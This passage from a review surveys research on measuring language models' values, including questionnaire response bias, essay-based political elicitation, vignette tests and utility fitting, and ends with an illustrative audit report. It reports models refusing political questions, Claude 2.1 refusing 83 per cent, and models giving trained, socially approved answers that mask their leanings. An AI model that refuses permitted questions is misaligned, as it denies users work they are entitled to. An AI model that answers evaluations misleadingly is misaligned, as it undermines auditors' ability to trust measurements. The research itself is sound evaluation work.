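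Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the replies. In 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies, the model clearly chose a side. These stances agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). This is good evidence that the models have repeatable leanings on these dilemmas under ordinary prompts, although they may have encountered the dilemmas in training.

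### Personality profiles made by response bias

Questionnaires that mix statements with their opposites can also show whether personality scores measure anything about models. For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

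A test of anxiety might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and average answers to the two kinds of item should be negatively correlated. In humans the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five main personality traits. In models they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, meaning that models that gave high numbers to one kind of item tended to give high numbers to the other. The share of the systematic variation due to response bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which gives 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

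An auditor could use this bias to manufacture a profile without rewording any item. Suppose a model has no leaning on anxiety but answers 4 out of 5 to every item. It looks anxious if scored only on items like "I worry about things", and calm if scored only on items like "I keep my cool". Standard measures of reliability were high for the models on tests with few or no reversed items, but fell sharply when the two kinds of item were balanced.

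The 81 to 90 per cent figure describes differences between models, so it doesn't rule out that individual models have personalities. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, hardly any of the variation would come from the trait. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, which fits better with weak traits than with a strong shared one. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but more biased than the average person.

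Market researchers also use models to stand in for human respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models the job and personal details of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item workplace survey as those people. On a score that combined five kinds of similarity to the human data, the best of 47 text-generating models reached 0.813, while a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers reached 0.824. In half of the ten product lines tested, the newest model scored clearly lower than an earlier one. The study measured how well models imitate other people, so it provides no direct evidence about the models' own values. But it does give reason not to treat plausible survey answers as valid or assume that newer models will give better ones.

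### Asking indirectly

Many models won't state political opinions, so Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had them write essays. In their method, PRISM, a model writes about each statement in the Political Compass, and another model judges which side the essay takes. They tested 21 models with no assigned role and in eight political roles, such as "right wing" and "authoritarian", and collected 11,718 essays. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.6 per cent of a sample.

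The models refused only 1 per cent of the essays, compared with 13 per cent of direct questions. Refusals fell most for Claude 2.1, which had refused 83 per cent of the direct questions, but 52 per cent of its essays were neutral. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi state that essays were also neutral less often overall, at 6 per cent against 9, but their figures for individual models average about 10 per cent for essays. PRISM therefore gets more responses, but it is not clear that more of them express an opinion.

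Most of the models leaned left and liberal by default, whether they wrote essays or answered directly. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.83 on the economic scale and 0.56 on the social scale. Assigned roles moved some models a long way, but Llama 2 hardly moved. That range is worth reporting because it shows which views a prompt can bring out. If role-play accounts of language models are right, the default is the role a model plays when the prompt doesn't assign one.

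Indirect questions may still elicit the answers that a model has learned to give. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested this with vignettes, short descriptions of people that vary several details at once. Social scientists use them partly because they make it less obvious that a study is about prejudice. In one experiment, about 500 people and 11 models played a landlord and rated how likely they were to invite various applicants to view a property.

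On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men. The largest Llama model rated them 0.18 points lower before developers trained it to follow instructions, and 0.05 points higher afterwards. Yet on a separate test with ambiguous stories, all 11 models leaned towards stereotyped answers overall. Weeber and colleagues conclude that naming a marginalized group triggers an approved response the models learned in training.

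That is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Mistral's model favoured trans women even before its instruction training. The tests also measure different things, because a model could favour a trans applicant and still make stereotyped guesses about characters in a story. A more direct test would describe the same applicant once with the group named and once with only indirect clues. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for race. It found little prejudice when the prompt stated a person's race, but a good deal when only the person's dialect suggested it.

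The format of the answer can matter as much as the form of the question. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) told a Gemma model about a boy who was afraid of failing maths and a girl who found it too easy, then asked who was bad at maths. Gemma chose "undetermined" when given multiple-choice options, but answered "the boy" when responding in its own words. On a five-point scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths. If an auditor had used only one of these formats, the result would have depended on which one they chose.

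### The case for coherent preferences

Some researchers think that models do have values of their own, despite these biases. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases of their training data. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of utilities (numbers for how much each outcome is worth) that would explain the choices. If outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a random variation $\sigma_x^2$, the model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

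$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit this formula badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted it better. They also looked for the utilities in the models' internal values, and used them to study political values and the rates at which models trade one good for another.

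Order bias alone can't explain coherent preferences if every pair appears in both orders, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all the options. But coherence doesn't show where the preferences came from. A prompt that made a model play a miser would also produce a coherent set of utilities, with money near the top. To treat the utilities as the model's own, an auditor would have to show that they persist across ordinary wordings and predict what the model does.

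In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose using methods that economists developed to value things nobody buys, such as clean rivers. These methods check whether answers respond to what ought to matter. Alexander and Kling had six models advise an imaginary household on whether to vote for a tax to improve water quality. They varied the tax, the household's income and the size of the improvement, and collected 16,200 votes.

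Two of the older models failed the most basic test. For a household earning $75,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years, and GPT-4o mini did so 87 per cent of the time at that price. Yet when Haiku was asked in a separate test for the most a richer household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so the yes votes may partly reflect the bias that Rupprecht and colleagues found towards the last option.

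The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that could be scored. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they valued bigger improvements more. But the amounts they would pay were about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, and that passing shows only that its answers are coherent, not that they are correct. Together with Huang's results, this suggests that recent models often have steady leanings under ordinary prompts. Whether those leanings amount to latent beliefs depends on whether they also guide what the models do.

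### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish between what people say they want (stated preferences) and what they choose (revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the choices they make in detailed scenarios.

So far, models' stated values seem to match their behavior poorly. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which the weight a model gave to various values correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with its ratings of related actions. In another, stated values correlated at below 0.3 with the model's donation choices. But noisy measurement would weaken these correlations even if values did guide choices. If a single question and a single choice each have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.4 times the true one, so a true correlation of 0.75 would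 appear as 0.30. Averaging over many wordings and scenarios would show how much of the gap is real.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' choices in everyday dilemmas with their choices when the prompt names the values behind each option. Larger models were generally more likely to make the same choice both times. Training models to behave well also generally made their choices more consistent, though not for one Llama model.

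But scenarios are still questions, and a model may treat them differently from real work. An auditor can test a value better by giving the model a task in which the value matters but nobody mentions it. For example, an auditor could check whether a model really favours taxing inheritance by asking it to draft a neutral briefing on the subject and seeing which arguments it leaves out.

### What an audit should report

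Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours an inheritance tax. The figures below are invented, but they show what a useful report would contain.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average support over 20 wordings, 100 runs each | 70% |
| Range across the wordings | 50–89% |
| Typical difference between two wordings | 12 points |
| Typical difference between two sets of 100 runs with one wording | 5 points |
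| Refusals | 6% |
| Prompts tried before one reliably produced support | 40 |
| Prompts tried before one reliably produced opposition | 640 |

The auditor should fix the wordings before seeing any answers. Otherwise it would be easy to keep the ones that gave the expected result, which would turn the audit into a small prompt search. Half of the wordings should state the opposite view, so that agreement bias cancels out of the average, and the set should include several answer formats. The repeated runs show how much of the spread would occur even if the wording stayed the same. The report should also give the date and the exact model version, because companies can change a model without changing its name. Alexander and Kling couldn't be sure that the two newest models they tested stayed the same between rounds a week apart.

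The last two rows come from an opposite-target control, in which the same method generates candidate prompts for both searches. If the method proposes candidates independently, these figures suggest that prompts producing opposition are 16 times as rare as prompts producing support, a difference of 4 bits. But a single pair of searches is weak evidence, because the first success may come early or late by luck. Even if both kinds of prompt were equally common, the search for opposition would take at least 16 times as many prompts in about 6 per cent of cases, so the auditor should repeat both searches several times. If the method instead uses earlier failures to choose new candidates, the number of prompts tried measures only the difficulty of that particular search.

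A company that wants the model to answer ordinary questions about tax policy needs this report's average and range across wordings. A company worried that users could talk the model into the opposite view should look at the 640 figure and at whether a user might type the prompt that finally worked.
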